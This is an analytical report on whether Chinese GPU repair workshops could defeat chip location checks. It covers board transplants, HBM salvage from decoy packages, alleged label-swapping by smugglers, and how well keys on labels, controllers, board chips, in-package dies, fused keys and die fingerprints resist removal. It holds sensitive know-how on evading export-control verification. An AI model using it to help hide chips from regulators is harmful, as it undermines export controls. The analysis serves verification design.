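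The repair shops that Gamers Nexus visited are not clear evidence either. The "banned GPUs" they salvage could be RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, which the export ban also covers, and their memory upgrades suggest they work on gaming cards. So the repairer who thought reballing a GPU was no big deal may never have tried it on an H100.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the workshops can't move a whole HBM package. Moving one doesn't change its memory, and its original board usually suits a server already, so the workshops have little reason to do it unless that board is beyond repair. If Burke is right that cheap board parts cause most failures, few boards are. The firms that spoke to Reuters also wanted to stay anonymous, so they are unlikely to publish videos of their most difficult work.

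### What a ruined chip costs

The price of an accelerator seems a strong reason not to risk a transplant. In 2025 Chow put an H200 at about $30,000 in Hong Kong and an ageing A100 at almost $20,000. Ruining one H200 would cost a workshop as much as the donor cards for a dozen or more RTX 4090 conversions cost at the time.

Export controls change this calculation because they make a chip worth far more in China than elsewhere. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 GPUs, five to six times the US price. If a location check kept out every chip that hadn't been transplanted, a smuggler selling at five times the purchase price would recover the cost of the chips even if only one in five survived the transplant. The costs of labour, boards and smuggling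 would raise the survival rate needed to break even, but a smuggler might still profit at a failure rate that would put a gaming-card workshop out of business.

A repairer has even less to lose with a dead board, because its GPU earns nothing where it is. Someone who spends $3,000 trying to save a $20,000 A100 needs to succeed only 15% of the time to break even. Before ChatGPT, Chow's department could buy an A100 for under $10,000, so the same attempt would have needed a success rate of over 30%. James (2026) reported in June 2026, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Repairers therefore have a growing reason to practise on HBM packages from dead boards, whether or not anyone asks them to get around a location check.

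## Can they separate the parts inside an HBM package?

A repairer who moves a whole HBM package only has to melt the solder balls underneath it. The connections inside the package are much smaller and closer together, and hardened resin fills the gaps between them. Workshops in Shenzhen reportedly break packages open to recover the memory, ruining many of the memory stacks. But the reports don't describe anyone removing a processor die from a commercial accelerator and getting it to work in a new package.

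### Layers, bumps and resin

In an H100 package, solder bumps join the processor die and the HBM stacks to the interposer, and more bumps join the interposer to the substrate. The bumps on top of the interposer are the smallest.

The interposer carries 5,120 data lines between the H100's processor and its five memory stacks (1,024 per stack), and each line needs a bump at both ends. Power and control signals need more bumps. Wiring this dense wouldn't fit on an ordinary substrate, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025).

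Each stack has 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a logic die that communicates with the processor. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through the dies, about 40 micrometres apart. The bumps under a stack are usually a little farther apart, but still less than 100 micrometres. Solder balls on pads 0.4 millimetres wide under a package must be spaced more than 400 micrometres apart, or neighbouring pads would touch. That is over ten times the spacing inside a stack.

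The hardened resin around the bumps, called underfill, reduces the strain on them when the silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts. The stacks also have resin between their dies. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, fills a whole stack in one step, while Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers.

### Getting one part out

When the solder under a whole package melts, the package comes free. A part inside the package doesn't, because hardened underfill can soften in the heat but doesn't turn liquid again. The technician has to pull or pry the part out of the resin, and the force acts on very thin silicon. The standard height of a stack of HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, is 720 micrometres. If it contains 13 dies, each has

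720 / 13 ≈ 55 micrometres

on average, including the gap next to it. That is about half the thickness of a sheet of office paper, and most of the dies are thinner because the top one is thicker than the rest. Patel and colleagues note that thin dies tend to warp and break even in the factories that make the stacks.

Heat can damage a stack as much as force can. The outside of the stack warms and expands first, so rapid heating strains the joints between the dies. Prolonged heating may melt the solder inside the stack as well as the solder under it, and then only the resin keeps the dies in line. The technician can't fully avoid both dangers, because slower heating takes longer.

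The heat also reaches the processor and the other stacks nearby on the same interposer. Removing the stack leaves resin and uneven solder on the interposer where it sat. A soldering iron tip fine enough for the pads under a whole package would cover many contacts at once here, and a scratch could cut the fine wiring just below the surface. These problems matter to somebody who wants to replace one bad stack and keep the processor, but not to somebody who wants only the memory.

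Data from the largest cloud companies show that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures, according to Patel and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with Steve Burke's remark that the part that fails usually costs three cents, unless he was thinking mainly of gaming cards. If HBM fails as often in China's H100s, a workshop that could replace a single stack would have plenty of customers. Ensei only advertises the service, so the lack of a documented case is somewhat stronger evidence that workshops can't replace single stacks than that they can't move whole packages.

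### Putting a part back

A loose memory stack is useful only if somebody can attach it to a processor. HBM makers produce the stacks separately, and a packaging plant later joins them to the processor, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains.

The machines that build the stacks must place each die to within a few micrometres, and sometimes less than one. They must also press evenly, because slight tilts add up from layer to layer. Attaching a finished stack to an interposer requires less precision, but the tolerance is still measured in micrometres. The 15-micrometre precision reported for CT's production line is more than enough for a GPU package, but an error of that size is more than a third of the 40-micrometre spacing between neighbouring connections in a stack.

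Even the memory makers depend on a few suppliers for these machines. The Korean company Hanmi had a near-monopoly, and in April 2025 it withdrew its service staff from SK Hynix's factories because SK Hynix had placed a large order with a competitor. Patel and colleagues estimated that within months, if not weeks, the loss of service would have left SK Hynix unable to ship its most important products. A repair shop that managed to buy such a machine would have trouble keeping it running.

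Some parts also fail in packaging even when everything is new and clean. If each joint in a stack of eight memory dies works 99% of the time, all eight joints work about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). In estimating how many AI chips China can make, AI Frontiers assumes that 70% of packaged chips work, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. Used parts with old resin on them would probably fail more often.

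However, some companies in China do have this equipment. In July 2024 the South China Morning Post cited sources who said that two Chinese packaging firms, Jiangsu Changjiang Electronics Tech and Tongfu Microelectronics, would join GPUs and HBM in one package as part of a project with Huawei. Huawei called this a rumour. Loose HBM stacks would be worthless to a buyer without access to a packaging plant, but a smuggler with industrial partners could attempt work that a repair shop can't.

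### Memory from decoy packages

The best evidence that somebody can take HBM packages apart comes from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026), which describes packages that exist only to get memory past export controls. US rules ban shipping HBM on its own to China, but whether they allow a package that combines memory and a processor depends on the processor's performance.

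*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) retells the scheme, in which one smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors. The packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors, and couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Technicians there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

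In *“韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, the Korean journalist 서 (2026) attributes this damage to heating too quickly or for too long. TechRadar, citing Seoul Economic Daily, also describes the failure rates as high, but nobody has published a figure.

The workshops can break a lot of memory and still make money. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack now sells for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. 서 calculates that the six to eight stacks an AI chip usually needs would cost $24,000 to $32,000. If a smuggler spent $1,000 on each stack, including the decoy processor, packaging and transport, and sold the working ones for $4,000, the business would break even with only one stack in four surviving. The real costs are unknown, but the trade could clearly continue with a success rate far too low for repairing accelerators.

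All these articles are based on The Information's report, so they count as one source. TechRadar notes that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Teardowns have found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, but that memory need not have come from decoys. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, some 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement. Traces of old resin on a stack inside a Huawei chip would be much better evidence.

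The report is still fairly credible. The Information spoke to Huawei customers and people familiar with the company's supply chain as well as to smugglers. Unlike CT in its factory video, one smuggler did not seem to be advertising his business. He complained that several competitors were now using his route and would attract the authorities' attention, and he planned to sell most of his stake in his company next year. SemiAnalysis had described much the same method a year and a half earlier.

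### Faraday and the "impossible" recovery

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes the earlier case. It reports that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E, an older type of memory, to the Taiwanese chip design company Faraday. The packaging company SPIL put the memory next to a cheap processor die, and Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could desolder the memory. The article points to a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the export ban took effect.

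Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. TechRadar reports that its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

Wang's statement is wrong about HBM packages in general if The Information's sources are telling the truth. He also had an obvious reason to make it, since the accusation depended on the memory being recoverable. But he could have been right about Faraday's own packages if they had ordinary bumps and underfill. He may also have meant recovering a stack that still works, which is much harder than just getting one out.

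Neither side seems to have supported its position with evidence from an opened package. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed that the shipments had stopped, which AI Frontiers says it inferred from the companies' revenues returning to normal. The evidence for both the start and the end of the trade is therefore largely financial. A distributor's revenue can rise and fall for other reasons, and it doesn't show whether anyone in China recovered working memory from the packages.

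### Were the decoys built to come apart?

If a packaging firm attached the memory loosely on purpose, removing it is poor evidence that anyone could remove the memory from an H100. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis suspected that the makers of the Faraday packages did this, using techniques such as very weak bumps of low-temperature solder so that the memory would come off easily. They presented this as their opinion and didn't cite a teardown. AI Frontiers also describes the memory as loosely attached, but it may have taken this from SemiAnalysis.

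The reports on the 2026 decoys don't describe their solder or resin, but the makers would have had good reasons to design them to be taken apart easily. The buyer wants only the memory, and the processor never has to run, so the package doesn't need to survive years in a hot server. Some low-temperature solders melt at about 140 °C, well below the 217 °C of the usual lead-free alloys, and would expose the memory to less heat.

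The high failure rate suggests that the memory is not loosely attached, since loosely attached memory should come off with less damage. But a stack's thin dies can crack even if the bumps under it are weak. The workshops may also be careless, or some packaging firms may not know what the packages are for and so assemble them in the usual way.

At least some of the decoys were probably designed for easy removal, which a laboratory could check by cutting through an unopened one. Until somebody does, the salvage trade is decent evidence that HBM stacks can survive removal from some packages, but much weaker evidence that they can survive removal from accelerators that Nvidia built for long-term use.

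### Why the processor is harder to reuse

Salvagers need only the memory to survive, but moving an accelerator's processor die to a new package would require the die and the contacts on its underside to survive. The H100's die is several times larger than a memory stack, so it is harder to heat evenly and has many more bumps to free from the resin. Somebody would then have to clean the die, give it new bumps and check that it still worked.

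It would also need a new interposer, which, unlike a gaming card's board, would have to match thousands of tiny contacts and come from a plant with chip-making equipment. Taking an interposer from another accelerator wouldn't be much easier, because someone would have to remove that accelerator's processor and memory without damaging the wiring.

A new set of eight HBM3E memory stacks would cost about $32,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price, slightly more than a complete H200 cost in Hong Kong in 2025. Reusing the old stacks would save that money, but each would have to survive removal too. Even a workshop with the necessary skills would have little commercial reason to take the package apart, unless the bare die were worth far more than a whole accelerator used to be.

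It would be easier to lift the interposer off the substrate with the processor and memory still attached, and mount it on a new substrate. This would leave the smallest bumps untouched, and the bumps under the interposer are larger. But underfill surrounds those larger bumps too, the assembly is wide and thin, and the new substrate would have to match it. The reports on the salvage trade don't describe this procedure either. It matters for chip identity because it would leave behind any security chip mounted on the substrate beside the interposer.

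### Larger stacks on a finished accelerator

Gaming-card workshops often add memory to cards, so an accelerator with more HBM than it originally had would suggest that they had learned to work inside the package. They made the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 by putting memory on both sides of the board. That wouldn't work for HBM, because an interposer can hold memory on only one side, so the workshop would have to replace the existing stacks with larger ones.

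Stack height wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because stacks of 8 and 12 memory dies can have the same standard height. Manufacturers make the dies thinner when there are more of them. With 3-gigabyte dies, going from 8 to 12 dies per stack would increase the memory of an accelerator with eight stacks from 8 × 24 = 192 gigabytes to 8 × 36 = 288 gigabytes. A buyer who runs large AI models would pay well for the extra memory.

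To enlarge an accelerator's memory, a workshop would have to remove all eight old stacks and attach eight new ones, exposing the processor to heat each time. If each replacement had an 80% chance of success, all eight would succeed in about 17% of attempts (0.8⁸). A failed replacement could ruin the interposer and everything on it. The processor's firmware would also have to accept the new memory. Neither The Information's report, as other outlets retell it, nor SemiAnalysis's articles on the salvage trade describe an accelerator with enlarged memory.

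### Extraction in the laboratory

Laboratories do take parts out of genuine accelerators. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes extracting a Micron HBM3E stack, with 12 memory dies and a capacity of 36 gigabytes, from an Nvidia B300 accelerator. To study details such as the spacing of the connections and the chemistry of the underfill, TechInsights examined the stack with X-rays and an electron microscope, cut through it to see the layers from the side, and removed material layer by layer.

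TechInsights examined a commercial package, so the doubt about decoys doesn't apply to its work. But the stack only had to stay intact enough to reveal its structure, and cutting it open made it unusable as memory. A laboratory can also destroy the rest of the package to reach the part it wants. Somebody would have to solder an extracted stack or processor into another package and run it to learn whether a workshop could reuse such a part.

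## Which places for storing a chip's identity could such workshops already defeat?

A board transplant moves the GPU package, with everything inside it, to a new board and leaves the rest of the old board behind. An identity key stored on the old board can therefore stay in one country while the GPU computes in another. If the key is in the compute die, it moves with the die and can still sign from the new location, so the transplant doesn't separate the GPU from its identity.

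Suppose a company registers a GPU at a data centre in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. It then secretly sends the package to a workshop in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, which solders it to a new board. A landmark in Singapore sends out a random number for the GPU's key to sign. If the key is in a security chip on the old board, and that board still has power in Johor, the reply can arrive within a millisecond or two. If the key is in the die, the reply has to come from Shenzhen, and over fibre that takes at least

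2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds.

A landmark that expects an answer from Johor would accept the quick reply and treat the slow one as suspicious.

An identity transplant works only if the part holding the identity can be removed from the compute hardware, the hardware runs without that part, and the part still responds on its own.

### Labels and serial numbers

A serial number printed on a sticker is the weakest form of identity, because moving the sticker takes no soldering and it is as easy to read on an empty box as on a working server.

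In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Some of the replicas were used again for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

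These are accusations, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that one of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, had pleaded not guilty. But surveillance cameras filmed the two men at work, and the Department of Justice published images from the footage, so this part of the account doesn't depend only on a witness. In its announcement, the department describes the preparations as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether the inspectors were deceived.

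Labels can also hide an identity instead of faking one. The Wire China reports that in another case, which led to indictments in December 2025, workers allegedly covered Nvidia's barcodes and labels with stickers for a meaningless brand called "SANDKYAN". A Justice Department photograph shows the stickers on a GPU baseboard. Nothing was left behind to pass for the missing GPUs, so this wasn't an identity transplant, but it would still have misled a customs officer who relied on the labels.

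The dummies could show a serial number, but they couldn't have started up and signed a random number, so an inspector who demanded a signature from every server would have exposed them immediately. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would accept periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, but an audit that only compares stickers with a list adds very little to the paperwork.

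### The server and its management controller

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to restart the server or check its temperature remotely. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it can also list the GPUs in the server. Storing an identity key in this controller would be convenient for a regulator, since the controller is already online and can respond even while the GPUs are busy or switched off.

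The same independence makes the management controller a poor place to store a GPU's identity. On SXM systems, a technician can separate the GPUs from the server with a screwdriver. A spare module has to work in any compatible server, so the GPU doesn't depend on its old one. The management controller has to work when other parts fail so that technicians can use it to find the fault. All three conditions are met. The evidence comes from the manufacturers' ordinary repair procedures, which are more reliable than a factory video.

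The controller could, in principle, detect and report the removal of its GPUs. But it belongs to the server's owner, who may be the smuggler. In Nvidia's confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also give the controller only anonymous information about the card's health, so it may be unable to tell one GPU from another of the same model.

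A management controller can still deliver messages safely if another part signs them. In the switch trays of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold the chips that connect the GPUs, the controller collects signed reports from several security chips and passes them to an outside verifier, according to Nvidia's documentation. The controller can't forge those signatures. For a location check, where the signing key is kept matters much more than the route the reply takes.

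The trays also contain a TPM, a standard security chip that identifies a whole computer. Nvidia supplies each tray with a private key already in its TPM. The key can prove which tray is responding, but the GPUs are in other trays of the rack, and their owner can move them without touching that tray.

### A memory chip on the board

A graphics card's board already has a memory chip for the vBIOS, and a manufacturer could store an identifier in that chip, or in one beside it, at almost no cost. The identifier would be harder to tamper with than a sticker, because software could read it remotely.

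A workshop can choose whether an identity stored in the board's firmware chip stays with the GPU. VIK-on's RTX 4090 ran without its old board's firmware chip, while Tony moved the RTX 4080 Super's firmware chip to the replacement board along with the GPU.

The third condition is easy to meet in this case, even though nobody has tested an abandoned board. A plain memory chip can't sign anything. It only supplies a number, which another part has to read and report. Once somebody has read the identifier, any computer can report it from the registered site, so the old board doesn't have to work. IAPS compares chip registries to the registers used to block stolen mobile phones by their identification numbers. Such a system can catch a thief who doesn't change the number, but the number alone doesn't prove which device sent it.

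Storing a secret key rather than an ID number in the memory chip would help little. The GPU would have to read the key from the chip every time it signed, and other equipment can usually read a memory chip that the GPU can read. The key has to be stored in a chip that uses it internally and never releases it.

### A security chip on the board

A security chip does keep its key inside and gives out only signatures.

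Nvidia already puts such chips on boards. Its white papers use the term "root of trust" for the part on which all later checks depend, and earlier data-centre systems did some of this work outside the GPU. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that servers of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, had an external microcontroller that checked whether the GPU's firmware was still valid. The GB200 switch trays have separate security chips for the management controller, the main processor's start-up firmware, a programmable chip and the switch chips.

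Each of these security chips signs a measurement, a hash of the firmware stored for its component. The firmware is in two flash memories next to the security chip, and all three would stay on the board if somebody unsoldered the component. Nvidia designed the arrangement to detect altered firmware, not missing chips, and its description of the trays doesn't mention any test of whether the component is still there. The security chip might therefore keep signing correct measurements for a switch chip that had been removed, though this is an inference from the description, not an experimental result.

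If a GPU's identity were stored in a similar chip on its board, without any binding, the workshops could meet the first two conditions, as they have with gaming GPUs. They could probably do both steps with HBM packages too, but nobody has documented either.

A security chip left behind after its GPU is removed would need power and a working connection to respond. A PCIe card has no network port, so the chip's replies have to pass through the server. If they reach the server through the GPU, removing the GPU cuts the chip off. On the switch trays, the security chips communicate directly with the management controller, and a GPU's security chip connected the same way could stay reachable after the GPU is removed. A designer could therefore make an identity transplant harder just by leaving out this direct connection, although a smuggler with good electronics skills might add one.

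The smuggler would also have to keep a stripped board running at the registered site for every GPU that had left. Those boards would take up space in servers that do no useful work, and an inspector who removed a cooler would see the bare pads. This limits how large a scheme could grow before somebody noticed, though it isn't a technical barrier.

### The same chip with a binding

If a GPU is bound to its security chip, it won't compute when a workshop leaves that chip behind. The workshop could move the security chip to the new board too, which shouldn't be difficult, because a security chip is small and cheap compared with a GPU package. But then the identity stays with the GPU, and the landmarks receive replies from Shenzhen, where the GPU now is.

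Soldering alone therefore can't defeat a bound security chip. The workshop would also have to get around the check in the firmware.

No workshop is known to have faced such a check, so how well one would work is uncertain. The 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 depended on a leak from Nvidia, which suggests that a check would stop the workshops at first, perhaps for years, but that one serious mistake by the manufacturer could then let them defeat it on every GPU of that model.

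### A separate die inside the package

A manufacturer could also put the security chip inside the package that holds the compute die, on the substrate or interposer. Board-repair shops handle the package as a single part, so workers who moved it to another board would move the security chip too, even if they didn't know it was there.

To separate the two, somebody would have to open the package, and the trade has much less experience with that than with solder balls. The closest evidence is the recovery of HBM stacks in Shenzhen, where the salvagers throw the processor away and break many of the stacks. For an identity transplant, the processor would have to keep working after somebody had heated and cut into its package, and the security chip would have to work after being moved elsewhere.

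A security chip might still be easier to remove than a memory stack. It would be a single die instead of a stack of thin ones, with far fewer contacts, and it could be near the edge of the substrate. The designer can make removal harder by placing it on the interposer, close to the processor, or by running the compute die's power through it. A binding is also useful here, because without one a workshop could destroy the security chip and keep a working GPU. This would disable the identity without moving it.

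Some accelerators already split their computing between two dies. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how quickly different parts of a rented Nvidia B200 could reach its memory. The 148 processing blocks fell into two groups of 74. A block took about 278 clock cycles to reach memory on its own side and 308 to reach memory on the other, which is consistent with a two-die package. If only one die holds the identity key, the other depends on it for an identity. Separating the two would be at least as hard as removing a memory stack, and no report describes anyone trying.

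None of the workshop evidence indicates that anyone could transplant an identity inside a package today. This conclusion is less certain than the one for a key in the compute die, because it depends on the limits of current skill and equipment. Both could improve, especially if HBM prices lead salvagers to practice more.

### A key fused into the compute die

Current Nvidia data-centre GPUs store their device key on the GPU die. According to Nertney, the factory burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100. These fuses are tiny links in the circuit, each of which can be broken once to store a permanent one or zero. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all its copies of the private key during manufacturing.

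At each full reset, the GPU generates a second key, called the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device key. When a verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, the GPU combines it with measurements of its state and signs the result with the attestation key. The verifier follows the certificates from that signature back to the device key and then to Nvidia. Nvidia can also revoke an individual GPU's certificate.

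Nvidia's developer blog lists the on-die root of trust as a new feature of Hopper, the H100's generation. According to the 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, have a root of trust on the die that checks a key fused onto the GPU. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that a verifier follows the same steps for both generations.

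The A100 is older, and Nvidia's papers don't describe an equivalent key on its die. A regulator who wanted to track A100s might have to rely on an identity stored elsewhere in the system, possibly in one of the weaker places. This is unfortunate because repairers in China already work on many A100s.

A workshop can't meet the first condition on an H100. Workers can unsolder the package, move it to another board and replace the cooler, firmware chip and server, but the fuses are in the same silicon as the circuits that do the computing. The second and third conditions don't apply, because no holder is left behind. If the transplant works, the GPU starts on the new board with its original identity, and if it fails, the smuggler loses both the GPU and its identity.

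A successful transplant could even make the move easier to notice. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to answer a landmark and investigating sudden changes. If a GPU in Johor had answered in 2 milliseconds for a year and then took 26, the change would stand out, although a new network route can also change the time.

Nvidia's location software seems to benefit from this placement. It builds on the GPUs' confidential computing features, according to TechInformed's account of the Reuters story, and those features include the device key. If the software uses the key to sign its timed replies, a board transplant won't defeat it, though owners can still choose not to install it.

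The signed measurements might also reveal some repairs. According to a post in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, they cover the vBIOS and the fuses. An Nvidia advisory describes how the company began repairing Hopper GPUs with faulty memory channels by programming fuses to switch those channels off permanently. Under some older drivers, the repaired GPUs could then fail attestation because their measurements no longer matched. A board transplant might not change any measured value if the new board carries genuine firmware, but a location check doesn't need to detect the new board because the key already responds from the right place.

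Caliptra, a root of trust that the Open Compute Project describes in its guidance on device identity, uses the same principle and derives an identity from a secret in the chip. The chip's owner can then add their own random values, typically in fuses, to produce a second identity that nobody can imitate with a leaked factory secret alone. A registry that used the second identity would have to record it after delivery, because it doesn't exist when the chip leaves the factory. Both identities stay with the die when somebody changes the board.

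Nvidia designed its key mainly to protect customers' data, and its white papers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from those the design must withstand. Extracting the key in a laboratory or relaying a check's messages to other hardware requires no rework, so the workshops provide no evidence about either attack.

### A fingerprint of the die itself

No two dies leave the factory exactly alike. Small differences in the transistors and wires make some signals slightly faster than others, and a suitable test can use those differences to identify the die.

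One way to identify a chip by its manufacturing variations is to build in a dedicated circuit, called a physical unclonable function, whose output depends on them. The chip can recreate its key from this circuit on demand, so it doesn't have to store the key in fuses. Flashbots' *ZTEE* adds that attempts to examine the circuit closely should disturb it and destroy the key. Such a key is as strong as a fused one against a board transplant, because the circuit is part of the die.

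The other way is to measure the differences with software on GPUs already in use. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose this as a replacement for stored keys, which they fear an owner with laboratory equipment could extract. Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks compete to update a shared counter. Each block reads the counter and adds one, so the numbers it collects show when it reached the counter. The order varies from GPU to GPU, and the complete list of numbers is the fingerprint.

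The owner could record a fixed fingerprint once and replay it from anywhere, so the program starts from a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. The seed determines which thread in each block takes part in the race and how long it waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send one unused seed, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

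Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 H200s they rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They did 10 runs with each of 2 seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

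This is a promising result for a small test, but it doesn't show whether a fingerprint would survive a transplant, because Tee and Happel didn't test with a new board or a new cooler. They leave to future work whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change in temperature. A transplanted GPU would go through all of these, as well as several rounds of soldering heat.

The experiment also can't show how much of the fingerprint comes from the die. The researchers developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of what happens inside the GPU. Each GPU presumably stayed in the same server for all its runs, so differences in cooling or power supply could have contributed to the measured differences, in which case a new board would change the fingerprint.

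But an unstable fingerprint wouldn't help a smuggler transplant an identity. The old board can't produce the right answer without its die, so the registered GPU would disappear from the registry. The instability would instead harm honest owners, whose GPUs might no longer match their records after a repair.

Timing is a more serious weakness. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the signals in a location check travel for only a few milliseconds. Each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 kilometres. If an owner could finish the calculation 1% faster than the verifier expected, for example by raising the clock speed, that would save 29 milliseconds and allow the chip to be another 2,900 kilometres away, which is more than the distance between Shenzhen and Singapore. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the run time has to be consistent and hard to shorten, but they give no figures for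 how much it varies.

The records would take time too. Daily checks over five years would use up about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to test each GPU for

1,825 × 8 × 2.9 ≈ 42,000 seconds,

or almost 12 hours, before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to under two hours.

Alpay and Alpay propose fingerprinting a GPU by mapping how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of memory. Their program needs no special access, so it also works on gaming cards whose renters can't get Nvidia's attestation. They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and recorded 358 maps. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average time, and the mean hardly drifted. This is better evidence of stability than Tee and Happel have, at least for a hot GPU on an unchanged board.

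Alpay and Alpay have much weaker evidence that the map identifies one particular GPU. They compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX Pro 6000 and assigned every block to the right card. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 active blocks and different amounts of cache, so the test may have distinguished the models rather than the individual units. They acknowledge that they haven't distinguished two GPUs of the same model, and cite earlier research for that. They also don't report a test on a new board.

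They also combined the fingerprint with a location measurement, using 168 internet probes to time replies from a network port on the server, not from the GPU. The timings placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre where the B200 was supposed to be, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The certificate combines both results in one file, but only the fingerprint comes from the die. The location result depends on the server, which is among the weakest places to store a chip's identity.

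### The placements compared

The table shows whether a workshop with the reported capabilities could defeat each placement. "Defeated" means that the chip's identity could stay at the registered site while the GPU computes elsewhere.

| Placement | When the package changes boards, the identity | What the evidence supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label or serial number | Goes wherever somebody sticks it | All three conditions; prosecutors' allegations with camera images | Defeated without any rework |
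| Server or management controller | Stays in the old server | All three conditions; manufacturers' repair instructions | Defeated with a screwdriver on SXM systems |
| Memory chip on the board | Stays, unless the workshop moves the chip too | First two conditions, from many gaming-card transplants; the third needs only a copy of the identifier | Defeated |
| Security chip on the board, no binding | Stays on the old board | First two conditions, strongly for gaming cards; the third is plausible but untested | Probably defeated |
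| Security chip on the board, with binding | Stays, but the GPU won't run without it | First condition only; no workshop is known to have faced such a check | Not defeated by soldering; depends on the firmware |
| Separate die inside the package | Moves with the GPU | None of the conditions for a working accelerator; HBM salvage is weak evidence that parts can come out | Not defeated so far |
| Key fused into the compute die | Moves with the GPU | None | Not defeated; a transplant achieves nothing |
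| Physical fingerprint of the compute die | Moves with the GPU, but might change | None; nobody has published a test on a new board | Not defeated, but not yet a proven identity |

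## How far can evidence from gaming cards be stretched to AI accelerators?

The workshops have shown that they can move a gaming GPU to a new board when nobody is checking where it is. Whether somebody could hide an AI accelerator the same way also depends on where its identity is stored, whether the old board keeps responding, and whether the work would pay.

Nvidia's current accelerators have their key on the die, so transplanting an H100 or a B300 would not separate it from its key. The evidence from gaming cards matters for accelerators with a key beside the processor. Older chips such as the A100 might need this arrangement, and so might retrofits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses mounting a secure processor alongside the AI chip. It estimates one to two years for development and another year for mass production and retrofitting, which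 is faster than designing a new accelerator. Anyone who relies on such a retrofit needs to know how easily a workshop could separate the two parts.

### What carries over

The people, machines and board designers needed for GPU rework already exist, and they move to whichever work is profitable. One Shenzhen repair firm moved from gaming GPUs to AI chips, and demand can also shift the trade back towards gaming hardware. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) cites chip traders who told the Financial Times in 2026 that Chinese customers were buying more gaming processors that workshops could modify for AI.

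The equipment used to rework gaming cards also works on AI accelerators, because both are built on circuit boards. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, reports that the features an attacker has to change on a board are a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip. For gaming cards and accelerators alike, a soldering iron and a microscope are enough for many board attacks, whereas an attack on the silicon needs laboratory instruments.

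Commercial workshops also set a minimum for what a state-backed group could do. Such a group could hire CT's engineers, buy better X-ray machines and practise on chips that no repair shop could afford to lose. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a state that has the chips, may have helped design or make them, and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The workshops are good evidence that a state could do the soldering, but they provide no evidence about whether it would have the access or knowledge that the paper describes.

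### What doesn't carry over

A conversion workshop only needs the new card to run. An identity transplant also requires the stripped board to keep responding to identity checks, which no workshop has had a reason to attempt.

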